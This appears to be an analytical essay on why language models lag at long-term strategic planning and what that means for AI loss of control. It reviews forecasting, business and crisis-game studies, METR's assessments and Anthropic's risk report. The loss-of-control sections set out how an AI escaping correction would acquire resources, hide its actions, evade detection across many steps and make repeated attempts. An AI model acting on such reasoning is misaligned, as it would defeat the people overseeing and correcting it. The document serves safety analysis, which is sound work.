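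*How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a 72% chance would score about 0.08, and one who always gave it 68% would score about 0.10. The gap was real but small, and the best models were already ahead of the public. The institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around the end of 2026. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, so its score isn't good evidence of a current weakness.

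To make a plan, a strategist needs good forecasts, and also has to think of the options and predict what would happen under each, even though only one will be tried.

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked business models in two studies, each covering 60 business models. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined evaluations from several models and prompts resembled those of the experts. This suggests that some of the weakness in a single answer is noise, which is easy to remove by asking many times. However, the study measured agreement with experts, who are themselves far from perfect at picking businesses that will succeed.

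*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts and simulations using OpenAI's models of the time handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed considerably overall but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Because the crisis was fictional, there is no real outcome to show whether the experts or the models chose better. Crisis games in general can show that a model behaves differently from experts, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on it, but they can't show that it is a worse strategist.

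On these narrow tasks, models are close to skilled people. They produced forecasts and rankings but did not have to manage the consequences for months, whereas the business simulations that went badly required hundreds of decisions, each affecting the next. These results are more consistent with a lag in carrying out a strategy than with a general inability to judge one.

### Three explanations for a gap

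The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when results are quick to check. According to Newsroom America, it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but developers struggle to use it when nobody can say exactly what counts as success or when the answer takes a long time to arrive. Choosing a new research direction is one example. Developers can run thousands of attempts at a proof and reward the valid ones the same day. Even if they ran thousands of attempts at a year-long strategy in parallel, they would have to wait a year to know which ones to reward, and by then the model would be obsolete.

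Another possibility is that the training text contains too few records of long-term decisions together with their outcomes. Company histories and memoirs often describe plans with hindsight, and they tend to leave out rejected options and failed companies. Such gaps can hurt a model. In the ALPINE experiments, a network trained only on example paths didn't learn connections that the examples left out.

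The gap may also be partly an artefact of how researchers measure the two kinds of skill. These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where models should be weak | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs quick, checkable feedback | wherever answers are hard to check, in science as well as strategy | an automatic score, even for an unfamiliar strategic task |
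| Text records few long decisions | wherever good records are scarce, even if the answer is easy to check | better records of decisions and what came of them |
| The gap is an artefact | wherever the test has stricter marking or poorer support for the model | the same marking, time and tools on both sides |

The feedback explanation fits the evidence best. Models are weak at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that is hard to check but not strategic. They also improved very quickly at ARC-AGI-3, an unfamiliar task with an automatic score. YC-Bench is harder to explain, because most models did badly on it even though it also has an automatic score. However, the feedback explanation predicts improvement only after developers train on such tasks, and they may not have done so.

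Writing fits the same pattern. Models produce fluent, grammatical text on almost any subject, yet Mowshowitz called them "remarkably bad" at writing as recently as November 2026. That is one critic's opinion, but others could reasonably share it, because the quality of writing is much harder to check than its grammar. If he is right, linguistic skill is not a single ability, and the parts of it that need taste lag as strategic planning does.

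The scarcity of recorded decisions is less convincing as the main cause. Mathematics has the same gap, since published papers present the finished proof and usually omit the failed attempts. Models still became very good at finding proofs, because they could generate their own attempts, which a checker could verify, and learn from the failures. Records of decisions may matter more in business or politics, where no such checker exists.

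The way these skills are measured explains some of the gap, though probably not all of it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted changes to large open-source programs. Its code passed all of the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. Mathematical skill is usually measured with checks like these tests, while strategic skill is usually judged by whether the work as a whole is usable.

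The comparison changes when science is marked as strictly as planning. Reviewers rejected both AI papers that agents wrote in the six-day test by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, and agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Both kinds of work are scientific, but they have much in common with strategy because the agent has to decide what is worth doing and recognize when to stop.

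Benchmark designers also influence how large a gap appears. Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Designers also aim for tasks just beyond what models can do, so a low score partly reflects where they set the difficulty. A model can also score badly for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as misreading a sales chart and so making bad business decisions. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

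Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer and failures have minor consequences. They are weaker where people have to judge the result or where mistakes accumulate, which is true of much of strategy but also of a good deal of science. Dividing the evidence into science and strategy is therefore misleading.

### Why this matters for loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that people can't effectively correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

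An AI system trying to escape correction would probably need strategy more than mathematics. It would have to get access to computers and money, hide what it was doing, and anticipate how people would respond. Unlike a failed proof, a failed attempt could alert people who could stop it. If each of 100 risky steps had a 2% chance of exposing the system, it would have about a 13% chance of completing them all undetected. As Witkin points out, mistakes rarely have serious consequences in METR's original tasks, and the tasks never involve other agents, so success on them is weak evidence of how such a system would fare.

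Safety may depend heavily on this weakness. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims that people didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

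The review's point about capabilities covers more than strategy, so it doesn't show that weak planning alone keeps the risk low. But if weak planning is part of the reason, some of that protection would disappear as models get better at planning, which developers are trying hard to achieve as part of their ordinary work.

Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities also goes out of date. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the risks from further development by extrapolating capability trends. The forecast covered only the next six months and assumed that the trends would continue. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice the earlier rate.

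How long this protection lasts also depends on what explains the gap. If the obstacle is a lack of quick feedback, realistic simulations with automatic scores could remove it quite suddenly, provided that what models learn in them transfers to the real world. If the obstacle is a lack of records, companies are now producing them in large quantities as agents do more of their work. If the gap is mostly an artefact of measurement, there was less protection to begin with.

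### Could other abilities make up for weak strategy?

A system doesn't need to be a brilliant strategist if it is overwhelmingly strong in other ways, just as a chess player with an extra queen can usually beat a better player. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as expecting that systems produced by a feedback loop in AI research could very quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

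Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It could compound because faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. Suppose each year's worth of progress doubles the speed of research. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the total never exceeds two years. A superintelligent system would presumably be better at strategy too, so today's lag in strategic planning would only have delayed the danger.

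The evidence for the start of this loop is fairly good. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration there, though it is uncertain how large the acceleration is. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

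But the estimate is for well-specified tasks, where models were already strong. Anthropic also told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from AI working on its own, so people were still supplying much of the direction. If models are weak at strategy, this reliance on people could slow the loop down. Suppose a tenth of the work of AI research is judgments that only people can make well, and these take as long as before. Research can then go at most ten times faster, however quickly agents do the rest. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it may be shrinking.

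Large numbers of agents could compensate in a different way. If a plan had only one chance in a thousand of working, 4,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. That figure is probably much too high for an attempt to take control. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts wouldn't be independent, and early failures would alert people. In computer intrusion, though, an attacker can often fail unnoticed and try again, so weak strategy offers the least protection there.

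Agents could also get their strategy from people. Someone misusing the agents could choose the target and the order of the steps and leave the technical work to them, much as OpenAI's researchers now choose the direction of their experiments. A person would be in charge at first, so this wouldn't yet be loss of control, but that person might be no better than anyone else at stopping the agents later.
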